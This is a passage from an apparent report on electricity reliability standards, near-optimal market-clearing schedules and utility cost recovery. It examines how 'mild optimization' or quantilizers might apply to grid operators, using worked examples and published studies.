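The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, wrote reliability standards for years before anyone had to follow them. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force found that several organisations had broken NERC's standards and called for legislation to make such standards enforceable, as recounted in the *Statement* (2007) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale power markets and transmission.

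Draft bills had included mandatory standards as early as 1998, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), but Congress acted only after the blackout, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC put NERC in charge of the standards in 2006, as Troutman's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards* describes, and in March 2007 approved the first mandatory set, which took effect that June.

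NERC still drafts the standards, which become enforceable once FERC approves them. The two bodies share enforcement with six regional organisations. Under the 2005 Act, FERC can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the amount must reflect the violation's seriousness and the offender's efforts to correct it. In the two-line example, ignoring N-1 saves $72,000 a day, so the maximum penalty would outweigh the saving if the chance of detection exceeded 7.2%. An independent system operator has even less reason to cheat, because most of the saving goes to electricity buyers.

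Fining a non-profit operator punishes its managers only indirectly, because the money has to come from its members or their customers. FERC's *Electric Reliability* lists a March 2008 order that gave guidance on how regional operators could recover such costs.

The ordinary cost of reserve margins reaches households through wholesale prices and then retail rates, which regulators control to varying degrees. Where electricity retailers must secure their own share of capacity, those that fall short face penalties, according to Resources for the Future's *Reforming Resource Adequacy Practices and Ensuring Reliability in the Clean Energy Transition*. This requirement works much like a uniform mandate, since a retailer can't offer lower prices by leaving the margin to its rivals.

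The one-day-in-ten-years criterion has less legal force than the operating standards. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) requires planners in one region to study their system against the criterion but, as Stenclik points out, doesn't require anyone to build enough plants to meet it.

### Probabilities in place of N-1

The N-1 rule requires the same protection whether a line fails every winter or twice a century. Ovaere, an economist, objects that the rule doesn't account for the cost of interruptions or the cost of preventing them, and that it can't adapt to bad weather.

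Suppose the chance of a line failure in the two-line city is 0.01% an hour in fair weather and 1% an hour in a storm, and there are 100 hours of storms a year. Applying N-1 all year would cost $26.3 million and prevent about $1.9 million of expected damage, while applying it only in storms would cost $300,000 and prevent $1 million.

Ovaere and Proost (2018), in *Optimal Electricity Transmission Reliability*, set the margin by balancing the cost of congestion against the cost of interruptions. In their model, this makes better use of existing lines than N-1 does and requires less new investment. The Dutch government changed its N-1 rule because of the same trade-off, according to *Development and application of a cost-benefit framework for energy reliability* (2010). GARPUR, a European project, worked with grid operators to develop a risk-based replacement for N-1. CORDIS's *New reliability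 criteria for power system management* reports that the project anticipated major savings, but nobody had yet measured them in operation.

The main difficulty is finding probabilities that people can trust. *Who should pay for frequency-containment ancillary services*, which discusses how to divide the cost of reserves, argues that failure probabilities are hard to compute and that improvements in them are even harder to audit. A new plant has no track record. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (2016) favours moving away from N-1, but acknowledges that operators would also need credible estimates of how likely their own emergency actions are to fail.

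Suppose the city's operator estimates the storm risk at 0.2% when it is really 1%. Because 0.2% is below the break-even point of 0.3%, the software imports the full 200 MW and saves $3,000 an hour while causing $10,000 of expected damage. An auditor could check compliance with N-1 by rerunning the simulations for that day, but would need several years of storm records to show that the 0.2% estimate was wrong.

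Cost minimization makes such errors worse, as it did with the pipeline, because it relies most on equipment whose risk has been underestimated. N-1 is less exposed to this problem because the software must protect against every listed failure, whatever the cost.

*Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) limited the estimated failure rates of lines in a test grid. The resulting dispatches survived 184 of 186 single-line failures without any N-1 constraint. The paper suggests adding the failure-rate limits to N-1, which would keep the simple check and cover the other two failures.

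### Data centres and electricity bills

PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., buys capacity in auctions to meet the one-event-in-ten-years standard. It fell 6,831 MW short of the standard in its July 2026 auction and about 6,500 MW short in the previous one, the first shortfalls across its whole region (PJM, 2026). In the July auction, the price reached the cap that PJM had set in coordination with the 13 governors and FERC, and PJM bought $16.4 billion worth of capacity.

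The cap held down bills, but it doesn't fully explain the shortfall. PJM's figures imply that PJM would still have been about 5,600 MW short even if it had bought everything on offer. A higher price might have attracted more offers, but new plants take years to build.

In *PJM Once Again Failed to Acquire the Capacity It Says It Needs*, the newsletter writer mestes puts yearly capacity payments in a run of earlier auctions at $2.2 billion to $3.9 billion, and links the sudden increase since then to the dispute over electricity prices in New Jersey's 2025 election for governor. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*.

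PJM's board responded with plans to buy extra capacity and to create a compulsory register of large customers. PJM could cut these customers' supply when the grid is under stress, and would compensate them (National Law Review, *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers*, 2026). PJM says the purchase can succeed only if states protect their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

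There is also some pressure in the opposite direction. In a 2026 challenge to a federal emergency order, the Attorney General of Washington pointed out that NERC calls a region's risk "elevated" when expected shortages exceed 0.1 hours in a season, while one reading of the ten-year standard allows 2.4 hours a year.

PJM's margin shrank although no one repealed the standard. A similar erosion of mild optimization would be harder to notice, because an operator that let its software search harder would have no megawatt shortfall to publish.

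### Full optimization within the limits

These rules spread a safety cost across a whole industry, but the operator still minimizes cost within them. CORDIS describes the aim of reliability management as meeting a reliability criterion at the lowest cost. In the two-line city, that means importing exactly 100 MW, the most that N-1 permits, whenever demand is high enough. If a heatwave has reduced each line's true limit to 90 MW and nobody has updated the model, the software will schedule 10 MW too much in every one of those hours. A quantilizer would make this error less often if its base distribution came from dispatchers who usually stayed a little below the limit.

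## Replays of electricity market clearing with near-optimal schedules

The software that minimizes cost within these limits rarely proves that a schedule is the cheapest, because on a large grid the proof can take longer than the market's timetable allows. The ISO instead accepts a schedule that is provably close to the cheapest. Researchers have replayed market days with several of these near-optimal schedules and found that the total cost hardly changes, but individual plant owners' earnings can change a great deal. A quantilizer would have the same effect.

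### From offers to payments

On the day before delivery, each plant owner sends the ISO an offer that states the plant's power price, start-up cost and physical limits, such as the lowest output at which it can run. The ISO then solves the unit commitment problem, which means choosing which plants to switch on in each hour to meet demand at the lowest total offered cost.

The on/off decisions make this hard. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) software begins with an easier, "relaxed" version in which a plant can be, say, 30% switched on. No real schedule can cost less than the relaxed one, so its cost is a lower bound. The software then tries plants fully on or fully off, discards combinations that can't beat the best schedule so far, and raises the lower bound as it rules out more of them. If z is the cost of the best schedule found, z* the cost of the true optimum and B the lower bound, then

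efficiency loss = z − z* ≤ z − B.

The software stops when (z − B)/B falls to the MIP gap tolerance, or when time runs out. If the best schedule found costs z = $1,001,000 and the lower bound is B = $1,000,000, the gap is 0.1% and the efficiency loss is between zero and $1,000.

Tolerances have become very tight. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, report a tolerance of 0.1% for the grid operator MISO. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), by researchers at two US national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, reports that gaps of 0.1% and 0.001% are common in practice.

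To set prices, ISOs generally hold the on/off decisions fixed and solve the problem again, as *Computation of Convex Hull Prices* (2020) describes. The resulting price, the cost of one more MWh, may not cover the cost of starting a plant, so the ISO adds a make-whole payment:

make-whole payment = max(0, offered costs − market revenue).

The plant then at least breaks even on its offer for the day, and electricity buyers pay the difference.

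### A loss of one dollar

Suppose a town needs 110 MW for one hour. Plants A and B belong to different owners, and each can run only at 100 MW or not at all. Running for the hour costs $2,000 at plant A and $2,001 at plant B. The town imports the other 10 MW at $50/MWh and could import more at that price.

| | Plant A runs | Plant B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2,500 | $2,501 |
| Buyers pay | $5,500 | $5,500 |
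| Profit of A's owner | $3,000 | $0 |
| Profit of B's owner | $0 | $2,999 |

Choosing B raises the total cost by 0.04%, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.1% could stop at either schedule. The price is $50 in both cases, because one more MWh would come from imports, so buyers wouldn't notice the difference. But A's owner would lose $3,000 and B's owner would gain $2,999.

Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, call the total of such changes the payment redistribution:

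Δ = |change in buyers' surplus| + sum of |change in profit| over all plants.

Here Δ is 0 + $3,000 + $2,999 = $5,999. The signed gains and losses add up to −$1, the efficiency loss. In a larger market, the choice of plants can also change the price, which changes the profit of every plant, even those whose output stays the same.

### Replays of New England's market

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda identified this problem in 1997. They scheduled 17 units with Lagrangian relaxation, an older method that splits the scheduling problem into a separate one for each plant. *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018) reports that the schedules cost about the same but led to different prices, so total profits varied by up to 6%. Johnson and colleagues took this as an argument against letting a central operator decide which plants to run.

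By 2008, computers had improved enough for Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren to find the exact optimum for a day with 276 New England units. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* compares this optimum with 11 schedules from Lagrangian relaxation, which cost 0.53% to 1.82% more. Before make-whole payments, these schedules changed the surplus (revenue minus offered costs, which may differ from true costs) of 109 to 141 units. The schedule that affected the most units cost 1.21% more than the optimum, well below the maximum of 1.82%.

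All 11 schedules raised the price in one evening hour by more than $45/MWh. On average they cost about $102,000 more to run than the optimum, but buyers paid about $360,000 more, because the higher prices also went to plants whose costs hadn't changed. An efficiency loss can therefore cost buyers several times its own size, but in Eldridge and colleagues' 2018 replay of a different market, average energy payments were slightly lower than at the optimum.

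MIP software found better schedules, and make-whole payments removed nearly all of the remaining differences between owners in a simplified model, but not in a fuller model of the New England market. The solver went through 38 schedules before it reached the optimum. In the 17th, which was 0.13% short of the optimum, a unit's surplus differed from its value at the optimum by an average of $0.04/MWh. In each of the next four schedules, all closer to the optimum, the average difference was $0.17/MWh or more. The last schedule before the optimum fell short by nine cents out of $10.9 million, and one of its hourly prices was still 1.43% too high.

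So tightening the tolerance doesn't reliably reduce the redistribution, and an ISO can't defend a schedule to a disappointed owner just by showing that its optimality gap is small.

In *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, Sioshansi and Tignor tested whether gains and losses cancel out over many days by replaying 2005 in New England with tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero. One generator's yearly surplus was $8.1 million with the optimal schedules, $7.3 million with a 1% tolerance and $13.9 million with 0.01%. Another generator lost $234,000 in one day although its output barely changed, mainly because the price in one hour was $60 instead of $502.

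Flexible plants had the most variable earnings. Some run for only a few hours a year, so one decision to start a slower plant instead can remove much of their income. Sioshansi and Tignor warn that this risk could discourage investment in the flexible plants that a grid with more wind and solar power needs.

The replay probably overstates how long gains and losses persist, because it uses the offers from one February day for the whole year, while real owners would have changed theirs. When the model let demand fall slightly as prices rose, the largest change in the system-wide price dropped from $130/MWh to $26/MWh.

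### Prices that don't depend on the schedule

Eldridge and colleagues (2018) used data on 1,011 plants from the PJM grid to collect 100 schedules with costs within 0.1% of the optimum. The worst schedule cost $28,000 more than the optimum, on a day that cost $29.5 million. Under standard pricing, buyers' energy payments ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, a spread about 270 times the largest efficiency loss. The 100 schedules aren't a representative sample, because the solver saved whichever ones it came across.

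The cause is the pricing step, which takes the on/off decisions from whatever schedule the solver found. Eldridge and colleagues compared this standard method, which they call Restricted pricing, with three alternatives. The table gives the average payment redistribution as a percentage of the lower bound on total cost.

| Pricing model | Which plants can be partly on when prices are set | 96-plant test system | PJM data, about 1,000 plants |
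|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | None | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Partial Dispatchable | Plants in the chosen schedule | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Tight Dispatchable | All plants, with limits that stay close to the real on/off problem | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Loose Dispatchable | All plants, with looser limits | 2.28% | 0.02% |

The last two models produce the same prices whichever schedule the ISO chooses. They approximate convex hull pricing, which sets prices to minimize the plants' total lost opportunity cost. A plant's lost opportunity cost is the extra profit it could make at the market price by choosing its own schedule.

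If the price is the same for two schedules, the most that a plant could earn is also the same. Its actual profit can differ only because its lost opportunity cost differs. For a schedule that costs z, all the lost opportunity costs together come to at most z − R, where R is the cost of the relaxed problem. For the optimum they come to at most z* − R. The changes in profit therefore can't exceed the sum of these two amounts, and neither can the change in what buyers pay for a given demand. Adding the two limits gives

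Δ ≤ 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − R).

The redistribution is thus at most twice the efficiency loss plus four times the difference between the real optimum and the relaxed one. The formula doesn't hold for Restricted or Partial Dispatchable pricing, where the price can change with the schedule.

In the town, the relaxed problem would run all of plant A and a tenth of plant B, so the price would be $20.01 whichever plant actually ran. A's owner would make $1 if chosen, and B's owner would make nothing in either case. The supplier of the imports would need a make-whole payment of $299.90, and buyers would pay $2,501 in total. The redistribution would fall from $5,999 to $1, far below the formula's limit of about $1,202.

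The buyers' bill also falls by more than half, and plant owners would presumably oppose such a reform. The example exaggerates the drop. With the PJM data, average energy payments were 1.76 times the system's cost under both Restricted and Tight Dispatchable pricing.

Other obstacles are more serious. Exact convex hull prices are hard to compute for a real market, and the looser approximation performed much worse on the small test system. The price can also give a plant's operator a reason to depart from its schedule, which the ISO must then prevent with penalties or further payments. MISO has adopted a limited version in which plants outside the schedule can set the price only in narrow circumstances. Eldridge and colleagues say that this version resembles the Partial Dispatchable model, so the limit on redistribution doesn't apply to it.

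### Drawing a schedule at random

A quantilizer would choose between plants A and B at random, and it might also accept schedules much further from the optimum than 0.1%. The losing owner would have an obvious complaint. Eldridge and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an owner who learned of a cheaper schedule that was better for them could call the ISO's choice "arbitrary and capricious". At that time, nobody had argued this in legal proceedings, perhaps because such claims are weak or because owners didn't know what they would have earned under the optimum. If the ISO used a quantilizer, owners would at least know that it had deliberately passed over cheaper schedules.

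However, the current way of choosing among near-optimal schedules is hardly principled. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* describes the choice as random, although in practice it depends on details of the software. Eldridge and O'Neill point out that such software tends to make the same choice on similar days, so the same owners may keep benefiting.

An actual lottery would be fairer. Suppose the tie between A and B occurs once a day for a year. A program that always chooses A gives A's owner about $1.1 million and B's owner nothing. With a fair draw each day, each owner expects about $547,000, with a standard deviation of about $29,000. Under real schedules, earnings would even out more slowly, since a plant that runs today is more likely to run tomorrow.

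The draw would change how owners bid. Under full optimization, B's owner can cut its offer by $2, win, and still receive the $50 price. A's owner has the same incentive, and if both make false offers, the ISO may run the wrong plant. But when both plants are already in the draw, a $2 cut gains almost nothing.

But weaker optimization also gives plant owners less reason to keep their offers low. Suppose the quantilizer draws from schedules within 1% of the cheapest on the $29.5 million PJM day, a band about $295,000 wide. An owner whose revenue only just covers a plant's costs could add $20,000 to the plant's start-up price. A full optimizer would drop the plant if a replacement cost less than $20,000 extra, but many schedules that include the plant would still be in the band. If the quantilizer drew one of them, buyers would pay most or all of the $20,000 through a make-whole payment. Traders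 have exploited side payments before, and JP Morgan paid $410 million to settle a case about its bidding in California. An ISO that quantilized would probably need stricter limits on offers.

Owners can also avoid the draw. US markets allow self-commitment, in which an owner tells the ISO that a plant will run regardless of the optimizer's schedule. This would guarantee B's owner $2,999, instead of an even chance of it, as long as A's owner didn't do the same. If both did, the town would have 200 MW and need only 110.

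Eldridge and colleagues worked through a similar market with 15 plants and five equally cheap schedules. Under Restricted pricing, strategic bidding raised the expected cost by 1.4%, which is more than most ISOs' tolerance. Strategic bidding did not occur under the Tight and Loose models. Changing the pricing model would therefore help a quantilizer considerably, although make-whole payments would still reward inflated offers.

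Self-commitment is already common. The 2018 paper reports that self-committed and self-scheduled plants made up about 41% of offers in PJM and 78% of committed plants in MISO. Many owners may do this because the software models their plants poorly. A quantilizer has no control over these plants. If the owners of the six gas plants on one pipeline all commit them in advance, the schedule will depend on that pipeline however mildly the ISO optimizes the rest.

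### Reproducing a result

An owner who lost money in a draw would want proof that the ISO ran it honestly. Ireland's experience suggests that even an ordinary market result can be difficult to reproduce. EirGrid and SONI, the island's two grid operators, reran 154 past trading days to compare Lagrangian relaxation with MIP (*Solver Choice in the SEM*, 2010). With a time limit of five minutes, the MIP software reached its 1% tolerance on 105 days. It reached the tolerance on six of the remaining 49 within ten minutes, but about half of the 49 were still outside it after thirty.

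When a run hits the time limit, its result can depend on how busy the computer was. So rerunning it with the same data may give a different schedule and different payments, even though nobody has done anything wrong. EirGrid and SONI also used newer software than the market used on the original days, and warned that even the standard method's results would probably differ from the published ones.

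On one day, the two methods' production costs were within 0.008% of each other, but consumers' costs were 11.34% higher with MIP. Across the study, MIP had lower production costs on more than 83% of the days and higher consumer costs on 57%. EirGrid and SONI concluded that MIP followed the market rules better, because the rules required the operator to minimize production costs. They recommended consulting market participants before any change.

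The way the Irish operators already used MIP as a backup is a useful precedent. They set out in advance when they could use it, announced each use to the market and listed the days in a monthly report. Participants could see when the operators had exercised discretion, even if they couldn't check the calculation.

An ISO could use the same safeguards as a carrier under a mandate, taking a random number from an outside source and having an auditor rerun the program. The program would generate all its random choices from that number, which would be published as the seed. For the rerun to match, the ISO would also need to record every manual change and replace the five-minute limit with a fixed number of computing steps, so that a slower machine would take longer but reach the same result.

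The seed should come only after offers close. Otherwise, an owner with similar software and a good guess at rivals' offers could test which offer was likely to win. Because those offers are commercially sensitive, a market monitor is better placed than a rival to rerun the draw. A rerun could show whether the ISO followed its procedure, but B's owner would still have lost $2,999 to a cheaper rival or, worse, to a more expensive one.

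Correcting data errors after the draw is harder. If the ISO reruns the draw with a new seed, it gets a second chance at a schedule it prefers. Keeping the old seed avoids that, but even a small correction could change the list enough that the same seed selects a completely different schedule. The rules would have to specify which errors justify a rerun and who decides.

*Day-Ahead Market* (2026), a procedure that California's ISO (CAISO) brought into effect in May 2026, shows how much market clearing depends on human judgment as well as the solver. Staff can ask for a rerun of the study for two days ahead, and a review team switches off listed constraints before the market run and logs its actions. An auditor would need that log as well as the seed. If there are no results by 18:00, CAISO can publish the previous day's results or ask participants to follow them. It can also suspend the market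 and rely on manual instructions and the real-time market. A quantilizing ISO could likewise use the previous day's schedule when a draw fails, which would remove the temptation to draw again.

### The pressure to close the gap

PJM replaced Lagrangian relaxation with mixed-integer programming in the mid-2000s to make its schedules cheaper. Eldridge and O'Neill put the saving in production costs at $90 million a year, while *Computation of Convex Hull Prices* gives about $500 million for PJM and more than $2 billion for all US independent system operators. The two figures for PJM are too far apart to use either with confidence.

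Even the lower figure makes a 1% efficiency loss look large. If every day cost as much as the August day in the PJM replay, a 1% loss would come to about $108 million a year, more than the $90 million that PJM reportedly saved by changing its solver. Closing a full 0.1% gap would save about $11 million a year. The true figures are probably lower, since demand is high in August, but an ISO that had publicized the savings from a new solver would find it awkward to justify giving them up.

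The rules also favor full optimization. Eldridge and colleagues think US regulators are unlikely to approve pricing schemes that might lead to a more expensive schedule, because market efficiency is a primary goal of federal policy. A quantilizer accepts more expensive schedules by design, so an ISO would first have to persuade its regulator to count the reduction in hidden risks as a benefit. Regulators have accepted the cost of the N-1 rule, but that rule protects against failures that engineers can identify in advance, unlike the hidden risks a quantilizer is meant to reduce.

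A different market design wouldn't necessarily make this easier. Sioshansi and Tignor suggest letting owners decide when to run their plants, which would end disputes over the ISO's choice of schedule. But the ISO would then have much less of a schedule to quantilize, and each owner could optimize as hard as it liked.

A utility that owns all its plants avoids most of these disputes. Sioshansi and Tignor write that for a traditional monopoly, a near-optimal schedule would raise costs only slightly. Sioshansi and colleagues cite earlier work that found that gaps of 1% to 2% were good enough for such utilities, and that competition between plant owners made more accuracy necessary. If one utility owned both plant A and plant B, choosing B would cost it $1 and nobody would lose $3,000. The utility would need its regulator's permission to recover the dollar from its customers.

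## Natural experiments in utility cost recovery

In the United States, a state commission usually decides which costs a privately owned utility can recover from its customers. Under rate-of-return regulation, the commission adds up the utility's allowed costs and a permitted return on its capital, then approves prices set to bring in the total. The efficiency loss from mild optimization would be one of those costs. Around 2000, many states ended this system for power plants while others kept it. Economists have compared the two groups to estimate how much avoidable cost the old system allowed.

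### From the fuel bill to the customer

Regulators call the total the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base).

The rate base is the money invested in plants, lines and other equipment, minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The table shows an invented utility that sells 9 million MWh a year.

| Item | $ million a year |
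|---|---|
| Fuel | 400 |
| Other operating costs | 200 |
| Depreciation | 100 |
| Taxes | 60 |
| Return (7% of a $2 billion rate base) | 140 |
| Revenue requirement | 900 |

The average price is $100/MWh, so a household that uses 9 MWh a year pays $900. Lenders financed half of the rate base at 4% interest. Shareholders financed the other half at an allowed return of 10%, which gives them a profit of $100 million.

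Suppose that mild optimization picks slightly worse schedules and raises the fuel bill by 2%, or $8 million. Most of the loss from a worse schedule is extra fuel cost, because the utility burns more fuel or burns it in less efficient plants. Under a fuel-adjustment clause, the utility records the difference between its forecast and actual fuel costs and adds it to later bills. The price rises by $0.89/MWh, and the household pays $8 more a year. Shareholders lose at most the interest on the money while they wait for it. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, explains that many commissions adopted these clauses after the oil price spikes of the 1970s, when rate hearings couldn't keep up with fuel costs.

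Under a price cap, the regulator sets a maximum price for several years, often letting it rise each year by inflation minus an expected gain in productivity. If the cap includes fuel, it doesn't rise when the utility's own fuel bill does, and shareholders lose $8 million a year before any tax saving, or 8% of their profit. If the loss begins just after a five-yearly review, they lose $40 million before the next one, when the regulator may build the cost into the new cap. Regulators often leave fuel out of a cap because companies can't control its price, and customers then pay as they would under a fuel clause.

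The cap also gives the utility a reason to stop optimizing mildly, since it could keep the $8 million a year until the next review. The delivery company had the same incentive, but it also had competitors. The utility is in much less danger because it can lose 8% of its profit and stay in business, whereas the delivery company lost about 65%.

### A return on equipment but not on fuel

Fuel clauses make a utility indifferent to the loss, which is weaker than giving it a reason to accept one. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that rate-of-return regulation rewards capital spending in particular. Suppose investors need a return of k and the regulator allows a higher return, s. If K is the utility's capital, its profit beyond what investors need is

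(s − k) × K.

Another dollar of fuel leaves this unchanged, while another dollar of equipment adds s − k. When the utility maximizes its profit under this limit, it treats capital as if its yearly cost were

k − λ(s − k)/(1 − λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the limit holds back its profit. The result is less than k, so the utility uses more equipment than the cheapest way of supplying the same power would require.

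Suppose the utility owns the six gas plants that share one pipeline, and its shareholders need a return of 8% but receive 10%. Once somebody has noticed the danger, the utility could reduce it by building gas storage for $200 million. The storage would last 40 years and cost customers $19 million in its first year, with $14 million going to investors as their return and $5 million covering depreciation. If shareholders finance half of it, they earn $2 million more that year than they need. Mild optimization would cost customers only $8 million a year and might also protect against dangers that nobody has noticed, but it would earn the shareholders nothing. The Averch-Johnson argument therefore implies that utilities will favour safety margins built from equipment over mild optimization.

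Cicala's evidence on pollution control is consistent with this prediction. Coal plants could meet limits on sulfur emissions mainly by switching to low-sulfur coal, which is an operating decision, or by installing scrubbers, which cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for a whole coal plant. Regulated plants installed scrubbers disproportionately often, and plants that had left regulation were far more likely to have switched to low-sulfur coal.

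Local politics may explain some of that difference, since a scrubber lets a plant keep buying high-sulfur coal from nearby mines. An Illinois utility law amended in 1997 counted fees for removing sulfur from flue gas as a fuel cost when a plant burned high-sulfur coal, so utilities could recover those fees through their fuel clauses. A legislature could do the same for mild optimization by making the cost of the extra fuel from an approved schedule recoverable by law.

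The accounting treatment of software also changes the incentive. If a utility treats a $20 million scheduling program as an operating cost, it recovers $20 million and earns nothing on it. If the regulator lets it capitalize the program over five years, the program joins the rate base. Customers then pay $4 million a year in depreciation, plus a 7% return on the balance that remains:

$1.40m + $1.12m + $0.84m + $0.56m + $0.28m = $4.2m.

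About $0.6 million of this is profit beyond what shareholders need. Capitalization can therefore make a utility more eager to buy a safer optimizer, and perhaps an unnecessarily expensive one. A cloud subscription is normally an operating cost, so without special treatment the utility would prefer software it owns, even if the subscription were better.

But capitalization rewards the utility for buying the program, however it is used. The added cost of a worse schedule still counts as a fuel cost. A utility could earn its return on a quantilizer while running it with q so small that it behaves almost like a full optimizer. To reward mildness, a commission would have to pay a bonus for schedules that an auditor had confirmed were mild, or let the utility earn a return on part of the extra fuel cost.

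### Power plants before and after restructuring

By 2000, almost half the states had passed restructuring laws that let companies compete to sell electricity to retail customers. Many utilities sold their power plants or moved them into unregulated companies, which had to earn revenue in wholesale markets. California's electricity crisis then stopped the movement, and the remaining states kept the old system. Researchers can use this split as a natural experiment, comparing how restructured plants changed with how similar plants elsewhere changed over the same years.

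*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) uses data on large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999 to compare each plant with itself over time, adjusting for its output. After restructuring hearings began, investor-owned plants in states that later restructured cut staff by about 3% and non-fuel expenses by about 5%, relative to investor-owned plants in other states. Relative to government- and cooperative-owned plants, which restructuring hardly affected, the cuts were about 6% and 12%.

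The estimates depend on the comparison group. Investor-owned plants in the other states may also have cut costs because they expected competition, which would make the smaller figures too low. Plants sold to non-utility owners dropped out of the data, so the estimates mostly describe utilities preparing for competition. Nearly all the savings came from plants that had used unusually large amounts of labour and materials. Fabrizio and colleagues found no measurable improvement in fuel efficiency, but they warn that their data might miss a gain of 0.5% to 1%.

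Fuel makes up about 80% of a fossil-fuel plant's variable costs, so a 5% cut in the other variable costs lowers the total by about 1%, and a 12% cut lowers it by about 2.4%. Regulated utilities had avoidable costs about as large as a 1% efficiency loss, and some had more.

The evidence on fuel prices is more contested. Transport makes up much of the cost of coal, so Cicala compared coal plants that had left regulation with nearby plants that hadn't. He estimated that leaving regulation lowered the price plants paid for coal by 12% but didn't change the price plants paid for gas. His explanation is that a commission can check what a utility pays for gas against public prices, but utilities buy coal under confidential contracts and can justify a high price by pointing to their location or equipment.

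Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in a comment also called *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, reproduced the 12% reduction with 87 plants that had left regulation and 119 that hadn't. The reduction shrank to between 3% and 5% when they used methods that give extreme cases less influence, and they couldn't rule out that it was zero. Seven plants owned by one Illinois utility, Commonwealth Edison, accounted for the difference between the two estimates. The utility had renegotiated an extremely expensive coal contract in 1992, years before Illinois discussed restructuring, and about two-thirds of its price decline came before its plants left regulation.

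Cicala (2021), in a reply under the same title, accepted that plants with the highest initial prices strongly influence the average, but argued that these plants obtained market prices only after deregulation. He also reported that both coal and gas plants cut their fuel prices one-for-one with the amount they had been paying above their neighbours' costs. Han and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the average plant saved 12%. For mild optimization, it may matter more that a regulated utility paid far more than its neighbours for coal for years without going out of business, which neither side disputes.

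*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) is the closest comparison, because it measures the cost of running the wrong plants. It uses hourly data on the US grid from 1999 to 2012. At the start, 98 operators each decided which plants would run in their own area. By 2012, 60 of the areas had handed this decision to a wholesale market. These areas switched overnight, in 15 separate events, so Cicala could compare them with areas that kept the old methods over the same period.

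Markets reduced production costs by about 5%. Electricity trade between areas rose by 25%, and the extra cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%. A 1% efficiency loss from mild optimization would cancel about a fifth of the total saving. The old dispatchers had higher costs usually because they lacked a good way to find and coordinate trades with their neighbours, not because they were avoiding hidden risks. The 5% is therefore evidence of how large a loss customers can bear, but little evidence of the benefits of a weaker search.

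More than half of the areas that joined a market kept cost-based retail prices, according to Cicala. If an ISO quantilized its schedule there, the extra cost could pass from the regulated market to the regulated local utility, and then to households. The utility's commission would have little reason to blame the utility for a schedule the ISO chose.

### Nuclear output and safety

Nuclear plants can help show whether the money regulation let utilities spend was buying safety. Almost half of the 103 US reactors passed from regulated utilities to independent producers. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. Their 2011 working paper valued the extra output at about $2.5 billion a year. They had 40 years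 of data on individual reactors, but three companies came to own a third of US nuclear capacity during the same period, so some of the gain may come from more experienced management rather than from the end of regulated prices.

Shorter shutdowns could be dangerous if owners achieved them by skipping maintenance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with those at the reactors utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected what Lei and Tsai saw as problems in the data and methods for one measure, unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to their criticisms.

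Even on Lei and Tsai's reading, the sales didn't make emergency shutdowns noticeably more common, so the regulated utilities' higher spending apparently didn't make reactors much safer by this measure. But an owner that sells into a market has its own reason to avoid such shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off. The hidden harms that mild optimization is meant to prevent may fall mainly on other people, so the nuclear result might not apply to those harms.

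### Room for losses and room for waste

The restructuring studies suggest that regulation can sustain an efficiency loss of a few percent for years, which is encouraging for mild optimization. They also suggest that it sustained surplus staff and overpriced coal in the same way, though nobody had chosen these for safety. For example, among plants that had burned coal from their own state, those that left regulation bought about 25% more from other states than similar regulated plants did. Cicala takes this as a sign that regulators had favoured local mines.

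Some of the apparent waste may have improved reliability. Fabrizio and colleagues measured a plant's output in megawatt-hours, so a worker who kept the plant ready for the coldest night of the year could look like an unnecessary expense. They suggest that political pressure to avoid blackouts may have led regulated utilities to spend more on capacity and maintenance. They also point out that a competitive plant has a strong reason to be available when blackouts are most likely, because prices are highest then.

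A customer who pays $8 more for electricity can't tell whether the increase came from a safer schedule or a badly negotiated coal contract. A commission can better distinguish the two if it requires the utility to report what the fully optimized schedule would have cost. But this comparison shows only how much mild optimization added to the cost, so the commission would also have to check the base distribution and the draws from it.

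### Prudence reviews and incentives

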